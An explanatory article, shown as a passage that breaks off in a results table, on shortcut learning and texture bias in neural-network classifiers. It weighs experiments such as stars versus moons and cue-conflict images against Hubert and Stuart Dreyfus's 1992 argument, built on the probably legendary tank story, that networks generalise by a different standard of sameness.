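# Shortcut learning, texture bias and Dreyfus's objection to neural networks

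## How a network learns a category, and what a shortcut is

Shortcut learning is the tendency of trained neural networks to classify inputs using cues that their designers did not intend. A cue is any property of an input that helps to predict the correct label, such as surface texture, an object's outline or the presence of a word. A network that labels photographs of cows may depend on the grass behind the animals. A network trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays may depend on a metal token that appears on one hospital's scans. Such a network performs well only while the cue and the label occur together. Texture bias is the tendency of object-recognition networks to rely on surface pattern more than shape.

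Philosophical interest in such cases predates most of the experiments. In 1992 Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus argued that a network that gives an unexpected answer may still have generalised, but with a different definition of sameness from ours. To judge that claim, we need to know something about how a network learns a category.

### Training and testing a classifier

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. In a neural network, the input, such as the brightness of every pixel in a picture, passes through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds the products and sends a result to the next layer. The last layer gives a probability for each category. The weights start out random, so the first answers are no better than guesses.

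Training improves the network's weights using examples that people have labeled correctly. A loss function turns each answer into a penalty. The most common one for classification, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the correct label, so the loss is about 0.11 for a probability of 0.9 and about 2.30 for a probability of 0.1. For every weight, the training program calculates whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. *Deep learning*, a 2015 article in *Nature*, describes repeating this for many small sets of examples until the average loss stops falling. The loss depends only on the answers, so two networks that assign the same probabilities to the same examples have the same loss, even if they used different cues.

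A network might reach a low loss on its training examples just by memorizing them, so developers hold back some labelled examples and measure accuracy on those after training. Many of the pictures in this field come from ImageNet, which is divided in this way. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the competition version, which has 1,281,167 images for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing. The photographs came from Flickr and other search engines, and paid online workers checked them against 1,000 categories.

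Networks differ in how they connect their units. In a fully connected network, every unit in a layer receives the output of every unit in the layer before, so each pixel has its own weights. A convolutional network slides small filters across the picture and applies the same few weights at every place. A vision transformer, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) presented in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cuts the picture into patches and processes them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words. A language model is a network trained on a large body of text to predict missing or following words. Developers can train it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular task.

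### Stars, moons and four groups of rules

Every trained network implements a decision rule, which assigns a category to every possible input. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts by sorting these rules into four groups, each contained in the one before. They illustrate the groups with a simple task, in which a network has to tell stars from moons in pictures of 200 by 200 pixels, each with one white shape. The training set has 2,000 pictures of each shape, with every star in the top right or bottom left quarter and every moon in the top left or bottom right.

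The widest group contains all possible rules, most of them useless. One such rule labels a picture "star" whenever it contains a white pixel. Moons are white too, so the rule labels every picture "star" and is right on half of the training set.

A smaller group of rules fits the training data. It includes even a rule that is just a list of the 4,000 training pictures and their labels, with a guess for anything else. Researchers call this overfitting, and testing on held-out examples reveals it.

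A smaller group of rules also passes that check, which is usually an in-distribution test. Such a test uses new examples drawn in the same way as the training examples, known as i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") examples. Geirhos and colleagues list three rules that would pass it here, one based on shape, one on the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars, and one on position.

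The intended solution is the rule the network's designers had in mind, which should still work when conditions change. A shortcut is a decision rule that does well on test data like the training data but fails when conditions change, because it relies on an unintended cue. To find out whether a network has learned the intended solution, researchers need an out-of-distribution test, which uses examples that differ systematically from the training examples.

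How the three rules would fare follows from the way the pictures are made:

| Rule | New pictures like the training set | Positions randomised | Sizes randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | correct | correct | correct |
| Number of white pixels | correct | correct | fails |
| Position | correct | fails | correct |

Geirhos and colleagues trained a fully connected network with three layers of 1,024 units. After five passes through the pictures in batches of 100, or 200 weight updates, it reached 100 percent accuracy on the training set, and it also handled new pictures with the same layout. They then tested it on 1,000 stars and 1,000 moons placed anywhere on the canvas. Because the network had learned to tell the shapes apart by their location, its accuracy fell to 51.0 percent, which on 2,000 pictures is indistinguishable from guessing.

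The position rule is very easy for this kind of network to express. A person would have to state it in a roundabout way, because neither "top" nor "left" predicts anything alone, but a fully connected network has a separate weight for each pixel. It only has to give positive weights to the pixels in the two star quarters and negative weights to the rest, then add up the weights of the white pixels. A positive total means star. Telling the two outlines apart wherever they appear takes a much more complex computation.

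### Why an in-distribution test cannot separate them

No number of additional pictures from the same source would have revealed the problem. The procedure that made the training set never puts a star in the top left quarter, so the shape rule and the position rule agree on every picture it makes. Both rules therefore get the same score on any test set made that way. More generally, the accuracies of two rules can differ by no more than the share of test examples on which they disagree. If 40 of 2,000 test pictures had their shape in the wrong quarter, the position rule would still score 98 percent, which would satisfy most developers.

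Ordinary practice closely matches this situation, as ImageNet shows. Its organisers collected additional photographs for validation and testing with the same search strategy they had used for the training photographs, then divided the additional ones at random. This is a sound way to measure how a classifier will do on more photographs of the same kind, but it also means that a habit of photographers, such as photographing cows on grass, appears in both the training and test sets. Adding data does not solve the problem if the new data reflect the same habit, and Geirhos and colleagues warn that large datasets usually still contain many opportunities for shortcuts.

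An in-distribution test can even favour the shortcut. Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, trained small convolutional networks to report whether a red block was to the left or right of a green one. In the training pictures, the blocks were near the top when red was on the left and near the bottom when green was on the left. One version of the network scored 100.0 percent on new pictures with that arrangement and 0.2 percent when the researchers swapped top and bottom, so it had almost completely ignored the order of the colours. Another version, which could not use the blocks' position in the picture, scored 89.7 percent on both tests. A developer who saw only the in-distribution scores would have chosen the first version.

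Out-of-distribution tests have a limit too, since each one breaks only the cues that its designers thought to vary. Geirhos and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on the stars and moons, and it scored 100 percent both in training and with positions randomised. This rules out position as the cue, but the network need not have learned shape, because counting white pixels would have given the same score. The white area was easy for this network to measure, since its last stage averaged its filter responses over the whole picture. A test with sizes randomised would show which cue the network used, but Geirhos and colleagues do not report one.

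### Inductive bias

Both networks were trained on the same stars and moons, but only one classified them by position, so the difference must come from the networks themselves. A learner's inductive bias is everything about it, apart from the examples, that leads it to learn one rule rather than another that fits the examples equally well. Geirhos and colleagues trace inductive bias to the architecture, the loss function and the optimisation method, and they also include the training data. Leaving the data out, as the narrower definition above does, makes it possible to ask separately what the examples and the learner contributed.

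The effect of architecture is partly visible in the number of weights. With one brightness value per pixel, the first layer of the fully connected network has about 41 million weights, enough to treat every location differently. The first layer of the convolutional network has 3,200, which it applies everywhere. Geirhos and colleagues remark in a footnote that this design would prevent the position shortcut altogether. Kayhan and van Gemert's experiment shows that the footnote goes too far, because the networks that failed there were convolutional. These networks can pick up position from the borders of a picture. A filter that reaches the edge must either stop short or run over empty padding, so pixels near the edge take part in fewer calculations than those in the middle, and successive layers carry the difference inward. When Kayhan and van Gemert widened the padding until every part of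 the filter passed over every pixel, the effect disappeared. The examples were the same throughout, so the padding, a programming detail few users would think about, decided which rule the network learned.

Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, compared the three designs directly. They added a white patch of 4 by 4 pixels to every training picture, in a position that indicated the class. All the networks were nearly perfect on test pictures with the patch and did much worse on pictures without it. Convolutional networks lost the least accuracy, fully connected networks more, and vision transformers the most. Higher learning rates, which adjust the weights in larger steps, increased the dependence on the patch in every design. The pictures came from four collections of small images, including handwritten digits and house numbers, so the ranking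 may not hold for large models trained for a long time.

The work of Dosovitskiy and colleagues gives some reason for that caution. A convolutional network has a built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together, whereas a vision transformer has to learn nearly all spatial relations from its examples. When trained on ImageNet alone, their transformers scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size. When trained on 14 million to 300 million images, they matched or outperformed the convolutional networks. A learner's built-in preferences seem to matter most when the examples do least to constrain what it learns. However, these results were accuracy scores on standard benchmarks, which give little evidence of which cues the networks used.

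### The question the example raises

According to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), the field still lacks a unified definition of a shortcut feature. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut by performance on tests. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) instead defines it as a rule that agrees with the intended rule on every training input and is shorter. This definition partly fits the stars and moons example, but a rule's length depends on how it is written. "Star-shaped" is a single compound word in English, but it takes longer to express as weights on 40,000 separate pixels than "in the top right or bottom left" does.

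So it is not obvious what went wrong in the experiment, or whose mistake it was. Geirhos and colleagues write that the choice of intended solution is "clearly in the eye of the beholder", and that a network cannot infer from these training pictures that shape was meant. One may conclude that the pictures were badly chosen, and that shortcuts show only that the examples failed to rule out an unintended cue (the flawed-data reading). Yet a person who looked at the same 4,000 pictures would almost certainly have gone by shape, with no more evidence than the network had. This suggests that networks group things by a standard of likeness that differs from ours (the different-similarity reading).

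The two readings can be hard to separate even in animals. Geirhos and colleagues retell a story from the psychologist Nicholas Rawlins about rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences of colour, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision. The rats were using the smell of the paint, and they lost the ability once the experimenters controlled for odour. It is equally true that the experiment was flawed and that the rats sorted the walls by a property the experimenters had not considered.

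Researchers can change a network's training examples and retrain it to test why it relies on an unintended cue. If the data are the only cause, examples that break the link between that cue and the label should bring the network's groupings close to ours. If networks tend to group examples differently from people regardless of the data, breaking that link should often leave the network relying on another cue that we would not have chosen.

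## The tank story and the Dreyfus brothers' argument

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued from the 1960s onward that computers would not become intelligent by applying rules to stored facts. By the early 1990s many researchers had given up on this approach and turned to neural networks. Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, who worked on operations research at the same university, thought this was an improvement, but they expected networks to run into a version of the same problem. *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1992) explains why with a story about tanks.

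In the early days of the perceptron, a simple trainable network, the army wanted a machine that could recognise tanks partly hidden behind trees. Researchers photographed a wood without tanks, then the same wood with tanks sticking out from behind the trees, and trained a network to tell the two sets apart. The network also correctly sorted pictures from both sets that it had not seen in training. To make sure, the researchers took more pictures in the same wood, and the network failed completely on these. Someone eventually noticed that the pictures without tanks were taken on a cloudy day and the pictures with tanks on a sunny one, so the network had learned to tell a wood with shadows from a wood without them.

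The held-out pictures came from the same two days as the training pictures, so only the later photographs, an out-of-distribution test, could expose the problem.

### Whether it happened

The brothers called the story a "legend". Dreyfus (1992) retold it the same year in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, in almost the same words, but left out the word "legend". Jeff Kaufman pointed out the change in *Detecting Tanks* (2015), a blog post about his search for the story's source. Neither of the 1992 texts cites a source.

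The writer Gwern Branwen searched for much longer, and concludes in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* that the events probably never took place. The many versions collected there differ in the decade, the country, the kind of photograph and even the cue, with the tanks in sunshine in some and under cloud in others. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky attributed the result to two rolls of film having been developed differently. One person remembered hearing the story in 1984 with pigeons in place of the network. When people cite a source for the story, it is a fairly recent retelling, such as Dreyfus's, and the citations go no further back.

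The tank story most likely began with a remark from the audience at a conference. In an email quoted in *Machine learning and unintended consequences*, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled a meeting in Los Angeles about half a century earlier, where a speaker described training a network to detect tanks in a picture of a field. Fredkin stood up and said that the picture with tanks was obviously from a sunny day and the picture without them from a cloudy day, so the network might just have learned to tell bright from dim. He did not say that anyone checked. Branwen guesses that people repeated the remark as a good point about method and eventually began to describe the possible flaw as an actual one.

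Branwen thinks the speaker was probably describing work that Laveen Kanal and a colleague published in 1964. If so, Fredkin's suspicion was probably wrong about the published version. Kanal's group processed its aerial photographs by comparing each point with its neighbours, which discards the overall brightness. Kanal later recalled that the method worked well enough that the Army agency funding it classified the final reports, which would explain why nobody published a correction. But the evidence that the speaker meant this work is circumstantial, and other groups worked on similar problems. *Analysis of Prenormalization Techniques for Imagery Screening* (1966), a technical report that the US government released in 2005, describes experiments with an adaptive learning program on images of aircraft, bridges, road intersections, tanks and backgrounds. A project of this kind could have made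 the mistake, but nobody retelling the story has given a date, a place or the name of a researcher who was there when the network failed.

This type of mistake does happen. Branwen quotes the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, whose students photographed 54 classes of insects in vials of alcohol. They photographed one class at a time, and the bubbles in the alcohol differed from day to day. The resulting classifier was surprisingly accurate. A saliency map, which marks the parts of a picture that most affect a network's answer, showed that the classifier was relying on the bubbles rather than the insects.

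The Dreyfuses' argument depends only a little on whether the army ever took the photographs. They needed an example of a network whose answers match its designers' intention for a while and then stop matching it. An invented example can illustrate this, but it cannot show how often networks behave this way, or why.

### The four claims

Everyone agrees that a useful network must generalise. Once it has learned that certain inputs go with a certain answer, it should give the same answer to further inputs of the same type. Dreyfus and Dreyfus ask what counts as the same type. Their reply contains four claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

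- (a) A network that gives an unexpected answer may have been using a different definition of "type" all along, so we need not say that it failed to generalise.
- (b) To share our sense of appropriate generalisation, a network must share the human brain's size, architecture, initial connections, configuration and "socialization".
- (c) The training examples do not fix a network's answers to new cases, so networks that agree on every training example may disagree afterwards.
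- (d) The remedy is to teach a learner concepts first and add experience later.

Claim (a) is about how to describe an error. The network failed if we sort the later photographs by whether they contain a tank, but it may have made no mistakes if we sort them by whether they contain shadows. Calling the result a failure assumes the designers' definition of failure, and Dreyfus writes that detecting shadows is "just as legitimate as detecting tanks". He does not conclude that every way of sorting is equally good for our purposes. He writes that people normally see symmetric objects as similar because of their bodies, and that we would call a device unteachable or simply stupid if it always treated mirror images as different but grouped together all objects with any red on them.

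Taken loosely, claim (a) is true of every mistake. Even a network that answers at random sorts its inputs into two groups, and one could call that grouping its definition of "type". The claim becomes interesting only if someone can state the other definition, such as "contains shadows", and use it to predict the network's answers to new pictures.

Claim (b) is much stronger, and the brothers draw it directly from the tank story, but the story does not support it. A network that sorts by weather shows that networks can generalise in ways we did not want. It does not show that a more brain-like network would have done better. Taking all the photographs in the same weather would have solved the problem without changing the network. Dreyfus is more careful in the book, where he writes that "perhaps" a network must share the brain's size, architecture and initial connections, and does not mention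 socialisation as a requirement.

In the book, Dreyfus also considers designing the architecture so that the network can learn only the kinds of rule people would find reasonable. He accepts that this works for toy problems. But he objects that in real situations people generalise in ways that suit the context, so a designer who decides in advance what counts as reasonable has built in the intelligence for one context only. This is a fair worry about 1992 networks, but it concerns flexibility and does not show that only a copy of the brain would be flexible. A single network that was unlike a brain and yet generalised as people do across many tasks would refute claim (b) as the article states it. It would not refute the weaker claim that networks generalise more as we do the more their structure and experience resemble ours. Researchers can test that claim by comparing networks that resemble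 us to different degrees.

### How identical training can leave different rules

Claim (c) is partly a matter of mathematics, and a network with only two weights is enough to show it. Let *t* be 1 if a photograph contains a tank and 0 if not, and let *s* be 1 for sunshine and 0 for cloud. The network computes

output = *w*ₜ*t* + *w*ₛ*s*

and answers "tank" if the output is above 0.5. As in the story, the training pictures are all either tanks in sunshine, with a target output of 1, or empty woods under cloud, with a target of 0. The empty woods give an output of 0 whatever the weights are. The tanks give the right output whenever *w*ₜ + *w*ₛ = 1, so infinitely many pairs of weights fit the examples perfectly.

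The starting weights determine which pair the network ends up with. Because *t* and *s* are equal in every training picture, each step of training changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them never changes. A network that starts with *w*ₜ = 0.6 and *w*ₛ = 0 ends with 0.8 and 0.2, and one that starts with the two values swapped ends with 0.2 and 0.8. Both classify every training picture correctly, but when shown a tank under cloud, the first outputs 0.8 and classifies the picture as "tank", while the second outputs 0.2 and classifies it as "no tank".

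The way the designer codes the inputs can have the same effect. Suppose both weights start at zero but the designer writes sunshine as 3 instead of 1. With squared error as the loss, training now ends with *w*ₜ = 0.1 and *w*ₛ = 0.3. A tank under cloud gets an output of 0.1 and an empty wood in sunshine gets 0.9, so the change of units alone makes the network sort by weather.

Dreyfus and Dreyfus name these details: the initial configuration, the coding of inputs and outputs, and the procedure that adjusts the weights. They say that even tens of thousands of examples don't determine all the weights, and that networks that agree on those examples can differ "completely" on new ones. If so, they argue, we have little reason to trust any particular network. They add that the success stories of the time came from training many networks and publicising whichever did best on additional test cases.

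Mathematically, such networks can differ, but it takes experiments to show whether large networks trained on realistic data do, and by how much. The book's evidence is NETtalk, a network that learned to read English text aloud by taking in seven characters at a time and pronouncing the middle one. When researchers examined versions that had started from different random weights, they found no consistent higher-order features inside them. But two networks can produce the same pronunciation in different ways, so this is little evidence of whether their answers differ. Later researchers compared the answers of otherwise identical networks directly.

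Claims (a) and (c) are also in tension. If a network's answers to new cases depend on its random starting weights, another network built and trained the same way may have a different definition of "type". But the claim that networks in general have a sense of similarity unlike ours requires them to agree with one another at least roughly.

### Concepts first, experience later

The remedy in claim (d) comes from the brothers' theory of how people become experts. A beginner at chess follows rules about features anyone can point to, such as control of the centre. With practice the player begins to see aspects that depend on the whole position, such as weakness on the king's side. An expert just sees the right move. On the Dreyfuses' view the expert no longer uses the rules, but the early lessons have had a lasting effect on the brain. Since future experts in a field receive similar lessons,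 their brains are already alike in some relevant ways by the time they rely on experience instead of rules. That would explain why experts tend to agree even though each has seen different cases in a different order. The brothers thought learning by association alone could not explain this agreement.

A network with random starting weights has learned nothing yet. The Dreyfus brothers therefore proposed that designers should model how concepts emerge and combine before training the network on many cases. They admitted that no one had any idea how to do this with artificial neurons.

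The solution in claim (d) to differing standards of similarity seems to require a common standard to begin with. The brothers suspect that a concept like "weakness on the king's side" has no definition and that learners pick it up from many instances in different positions. If so, shared lessons would produce shared concepts only if the pupils already extended those instances to new positions in similar ways. In people, the common standard could come from having similar brains, which leads back to claim (b).

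The brothers saw no obvious theoretical reason why networks could not master a game like chess, where human biological needs and social habits play little part, though they called the practical problems immense. They saw no ground for optimism about general artificial intelligence in the twenty-first century. The book already describes a backgammon program that counts against the need for lessons. The program reached the level of a good tournament player by playing hundreds of thousands of games against itself, without any principles or recommended moves from experts. In 2017 DeepMind showed the same for chess with AlphaZero, a network combined with a search procedure, which learned from games against itself and became stronger than any human player. So expertise in a closed domain does not require concepts first. Neither program is much evidence for or against claim (b), since a program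 can win at chess without seeing a position as a person would.

### An older distinction

The idea behind these claims is older than the tank story. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, Dreyfus (1965) listed abilities that he thought no digital computer program could have. One was "essence/accident discrimination", the ability to tell what matters in a situation from what merely happens to be there.

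Dreyfus's main example was work by Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon on programs that solved logic problems. One version used a simplified form of each problem to plan its solution. For this, the researchers had divided twelve permitted operations into eight "essential" ones, such as replacing "P or P" with "P", and four "inessential" ones, such as replacing "P or Q" with "Q or P". Dreyfus pointed out that they had done this sorting themselves, before the programming began, and that it was the part that took insight. He made a similar point about pattern recognition, saying that when people see a distorted figure, they recognise the same simple traits as in a clean one, along with some accidental additions and omissions, and ignore noise as inessential.

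In 1992 Dreyfus made the same complaint about trained networks. Programmers in the 1960s had supplied the distinction between essential and incidental features by hand, and he now argued that the person who decides which examples are good ones is "furnishing the intelligence". Unlike the logic program, which had no way to pick out what was essential, a trained network always picks something out. In the tank story it picks out the weather, which the researchers regarded as incidental. Whether the weather is incidental depends on what one wants to know, and a meteorologist with the same photographs would regard the tanks as incidental.

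### Why examples alone cannot define sameness

Dreyfus and Dreyfus support their argument with a remark about intelligence tests. Questions that ask people to continue a sequence really have more than one possible answer, they write, but most people share a sense of which answer is simple and reasonable. They give no numbers, but it is easy to find some. Most people would continue 2, 4, 6 with 8. The formula

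2*n* + *c*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)

also gives 2, 4 and 6 for *n* = 1, 2 and 3, because the second part is then zero. For *n* = 4 it gives 8 + 6*c*. With *c* = 1 the next number is 14, and a suitable *c* will produce any number one likes.

That formula is obviously contrived, but an alternative continuation need not be. Most people would continue 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 with 32. But these are also the largest numbers of regions a circle can be divided into when straight lines join every pair of one, two, three, four and five points on its edge. With six points, the largest number is 31. Someone who had been thinking about circles would not be wrong to answer 31.

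In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman turned this into a problem about all learning from experience. He invented the word "grue", which applies to things examined before some time *t* if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined before *t* is green, and therefore also grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two statements imply different colors for emeralds first examined after *t*.

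Goodman argued that mentioning a time in its definition doesn't disqualify "grue", because whether a word's definition needs a time depends on the words one starts with. The word "bleen" applies to things examined before *t* if they are blue, and to other things if they are green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention a time to define "green", since green things are grue if examined before *t* and bleen otherwise. Goodman thought we should prefer "green" because people have used it, and words that pick out the same things, in far more past predictions. He called this entrenchment. It is a fact about a community's habits, so it is closer to what the Dreyfuses call socialisation than to the size or wiring of the brain.

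In a later essay, *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972), Goodman argued that we say very little by calling two things similar unless we add in what respect. At an airport check-in, which bags are most alike depends on who is comparing them and for what purpose. An onlooker may compare them by shape and colour, the pilot by weight, and the passengers by destination and owner.

The physicist Satosi Watanabe proved that counting shared properties cannot measure overall similarity if every logical combination of properties counts as a property. Any two distinguishable things then share exactly as many properties as any other two, so an ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as one swan is to another. Watanabe named this result the theorem of the ugly duckling and discussed it in *Knowing and Guessing* (1969).

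The photographs in the tank story are enough for a small count. They could be of four kinds: a tank in sunshine, a tank under cloud, an empty wood in sunshine, and an empty wood under cloud. A property is then any selection from the four kinds, which makes 2⁴ = 16 properties, counting the one that no photograph has. Here are those that a photograph of a tank in sunshine shares with each of the other kinds:

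| Compared with a tank in sunshine | Properties in common | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Tank under cloud | tank; tank or sunshine; tank or cloud; any photograph | 4 |
| Empty wood in sunshine | sunshine; tank or sunshine; sunshine or no tank; any photograph | 4 |
| Empty wood under cloud | tank in sunshine or empty under cloud; tank or cloud; sunshine or no tank; any photograph | 4 |

With *n* kinds, any two share 2ⁿ⁻² properties, because the selection that defines a shared property must include both kinds and may include or omit each of the others. Nobody gives "tank in sunshine or empty under cloud" the same weight as "tank", and Watanabe's point is that a learner has to weight some properties more than others to make two tanks more alike than a tank and an empty wood. Counting properties cannot supply those weights.

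This gives claim (a) solid support and helps explain claim (c), but it doesn't support claim (b). People must also get their weights from something other than the examples in front of them, whether the brain, the body or upbringing. A network gets them from its inductive bias. Goodman's and Watanabe's arguments allow that two very different learners could end up with much the same weights.

### Why the tank story cannot settle the matter

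In the story, weather is a confounder, a factor that varies with the label in the collected data but is not what the label describes. The training photographs show only tanks in sunshine and empty woods under cloud. A rule that fits them can give either answer for tanks under cloud and either answer for empty woods in sunshine, so there are four such rules. One answers "tank" when there is a tank, another when there is sunshine, a third when there are both, and the fourth when there is at least one of them.

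We cannot tell from the later photographs whether the network had learned to look for sunshine or for tanks in sunshine. Dreyfus and Dreyfus do not mention the weather on the day of the final test. If it was cloudy throughout, a network that had learned either one would have answered "no tank" every time.

Both readings of shortcuts fit the story equally well. On the flawed-data reading, the fault lies with the researchers, who took their photographs on the wrong days and so never showed the network examples that separated tanks from weather. On the different-similarity reading, the network sorted the photographs by light and shade, where a person would have sorted them by tanks. The Dreyfuses lean towards the second reading when they say that the shadows were not what stood out for the researchers. But the researchers had arranged for the tanks to be there and knew what they were looking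 for. A stranger who was given the two piles of photographs, with the tanks half hidden behind trees, and told nothing about the army might well have said that one pile was from a sunny day.

### Four tests that could

Better evidence would have to come from experiments for which the two readings imply different results. Four questions distinguish the readings, and the answer to each can be a matter of degree.

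| Question | Flawed-data reading expects | Different-similarity reading expects |
|---|---|---|
| Do people given only the same examples pick another cue? | No, people often pick the unintended cue too | Yes, people settle on a cue that the network does not use |
| Does the network keep its preference when both cues predict equally well? | No, networks split, or follow small imbalances in the examples | Yes, network after network leans towards the same cue, and people lean the other way |
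| Does changing only the data change the preference? | Yes, the network moves to the intended cue | Not for long, since the old preference persists or another unintended cue takes over |
| Does the cue fail elsewhere? | Yes, it stops predicting the label | Not always, and some cues go on predicting although people do not use them |

It is hard to compare people and networks fairly. The labels have to be meaningless, such as "A" and "B", because people who see the word "tank" will know what to look for. Even then, people have years of experience, while the network may have seen only the training set. If people sort the pictures by shape and the network sorts them by brightness, the cause could be a different standard of similarity or just having seen different examples. Using unfamiliar objects reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

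Equal predictivity means that each cue forecasts the label as well as the other in the training data. This condition matters because real datasets seldom meet it. If brightness identified the label in 99 percent of the training pictures and the visible part of the tank in only 80 percent, almost any learner that reduces its loss would come to depend on brightness, and we would learn nothing about its inductive bias. The two cues were equal in the tank story, but there were no test pictures in which they indicated different labels, and there was only one network. If several networks trained on equally predictive cues consistently follow the same cue in such pictures, the cause must be their inductive bias. If they instead follow different cues, as the two-weight networks above do when their starting values differ, the Dreyfuses are right about claim (c), but there is no shared network standard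 to contrast with ours.

The results of changing the data also need careful interpretation. If the photographer had taken both sets of pictures in all weathers, the network could not have scored well by using brightness. It might then have learned to detect the tanks, or the tracks they left in the mud. Success after such a change proves that the data can override a preference, but the network may still have had that preference to begin with. It helps to know how much correction the network needed. In the two-weight example, adding one photograph of a tank under cloud and training until the loss reaches zero forces *w*ₜ to 1 and *w*ₛ to 0. If a network still used brightness after training on thousands of such photographs, it would be harder to blame the way the pictures were taken.

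The weather cue and Dietterich's bubbles would both fail as soon as the photographer came back on another day. The flawed-data reading fits these cases best. Now suppose that some cue invisible to people kept predicting tanks in photographs from other countries, seasons and cameras. Then nobody would have collected the data badly, and a rule based on the cue would not be a shortcut in the strict sense, because it would not fail when conditions changed. People and networks would just rely on different regularities, which is what the Dreyfuses had in mind. But it is hard to know when one has tested a cue on enough new photographs. Photographers in different countries may follow the same routine, so a cue can work in three new collections and still fail in the fourth.

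## The experiment that set texture against shape

In the tank story, nobody could tell which rule the network had learned, because there was no known test picture in which the tanks and the weather pointed to different answers. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) made pictures in which shape and texture did. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* they report that convolutional networks (CNNs) tended to go by texture, classifying a cat with elephant skin as an elephant, while people still saw a cat. The result attracted much attention because many researchers had assumed that these networks recognise objects by their shapes.

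### The belief in shape

On the usual account, the early layers of a convolutional network detect edges, later layers combine edges into parts such as wheels, and the last layers combine parts into objects. The *Nature* article *Deep learning* gave this account in 2015. In the same year the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte wrote that a network acquires "complex knowledge about the kinds of shapes associated with each category". Some evidence supported this view. Researchers who visualised what the later layers responded to often saw parts of objects, and Samuel Ritter and colleagues found in 2017 that networks matched objects by shape more than by colour. But a preference for shape over colour does not show whether networks also prefer shape to texture.

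Other results fitted less well. Networks were poor at recognising sketches, which keep an object's outlines and leave out its texture. Brendel and Bethge (2019) then showed in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* how much a network can do without seeing whole outlines. They modified ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network with 50 layers, so that it could examine a picture only in small square patches. The modified network, called a BagNet, scores every patch for each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories, averages the scores over the picture and picks the category with the highest average. Because an average does not depend on order, a BagNet ignores how the patches are arranged, and five loose wheels would give it more evidence for "bicycle" than a photograph of a bicycle.

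The pictures are 224 pixels wide. With patches of 17 by 17 pixels, the BagNet's five best guesses included the right category for 80.5 percent of the test pictures. This top-5 accuracy is about as good as that of AlexNet, the network whose success in 2012 drew attention to deep learning. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, the BagNet reached 87.6 percent, compared with 92.9 percent for an unmodified ResNet-50.

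Because the final score is an average, the patches that contributed most are easy to identify. For the tench, a large fish, these patches often showed fingers against a greenish background, since ImageNet's photographs of tench typically show someone holding the fish up.

BagNets show that local cues are enough for high accuracy on ImageNet. Ordinary networks could still use the arrangement of the parts, so Brendel and Bethge also tested VGG-16, an older 16-layer convolutional network. They scrambled photographs in a way that kept the local patterns but destroyed the overall layout. VGG-16 correctly classified 90.1 percent of the originals and 79.4 percent of the scrambled versions, which people found much harder to recognise. It also combined little information from parts more than about 30 pixels apart, although deeper and more accurate networks combined more.

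### Putting elephant skin on a cat

Geirhos and colleagues first tested images with some cues removed. People recognised black silhouettes and edge drawings much better than the networks did, but this could have been because the networks had never seen anything like a silhouette in training. A cue-conflict image, which combines the shape of one class with the texture of another, reduces this problem because it contains both cues and looks more like a natural picture.

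They made these images by style transfer, a method that Leon Gatys, Alexander Ecker and Matthias Bethge published in 2016. It uses two pictures, such as a photograph of a cat and a close-up of elephant skin, and a trained convolutional network whose weights stay fixed. A program adjusts the pixels of a third picture, step by step, to reduce the sum of two penalties.

One penalty preserves the shape. It is large if the network's filters respond differently to the new picture than to the cat at the same places. The other penalty brings in the texture, and it must not depend on place, since elephant skin looks much the same all over. If *F*ᵢₖ is the response of filter *i* at position *k*, the program computes for every pair of filters

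*G*ᵢⱼ = Σₖ *F*ᵢₖ*F*ⱼₖ

and penalises any difference between the new picture's values and those of the skin. Suppose that a filter for wrinkles responds with 3 at one place and 0 at another, while a filter for grey responds with 2 and 1. The sum for this pair is 3 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 6. If the two places change positions, the sum is still 6. So *G* records that wrinkles and grey go together, but not where.

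For the shapes, Geirhos and colleagues used 160 photographs of objects on a white background, ten from each of 16 everyday categories such as cat, bicycle, bottle and truck. For the textures they used 48 pictures, three per category. The animal textures showed skin or fur. A bottle has no such distinctive surface, so the bottle textures showed many bottles side by side. They kept only photographs and textures that all four networks in the study classified correctly when each was shown alone. They then made five images for each of the 16 × 16 pairings of shape and texture categories, 1,280 in total. In 80 of these the shape and texture belong to the same category, which leaves 1,200 images in which they conflict.

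### What people and networks answered

Observers saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by 200 milliseconds of visual noise, and then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 category icons. The noise was meant to limit feedback within the brain, which networks of this kind lack. Geirhos and colleagues told observers that there was no right or wrong answer. They gave the networks the same images and translated the networks' 1,000 categories into the 16, so that "tabby cat" counted as "cat".

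Altogether 97 observers completed 48,560 trials in nine experiments. Only ten of them took the main cue-conflict test, but each of the ten saw all 1,280 images. Shape bias is the number of correct shape answers divided by the number of answers that match either the shape or the texture:

| | Shape bias | Texture answers, as a share of the same total |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
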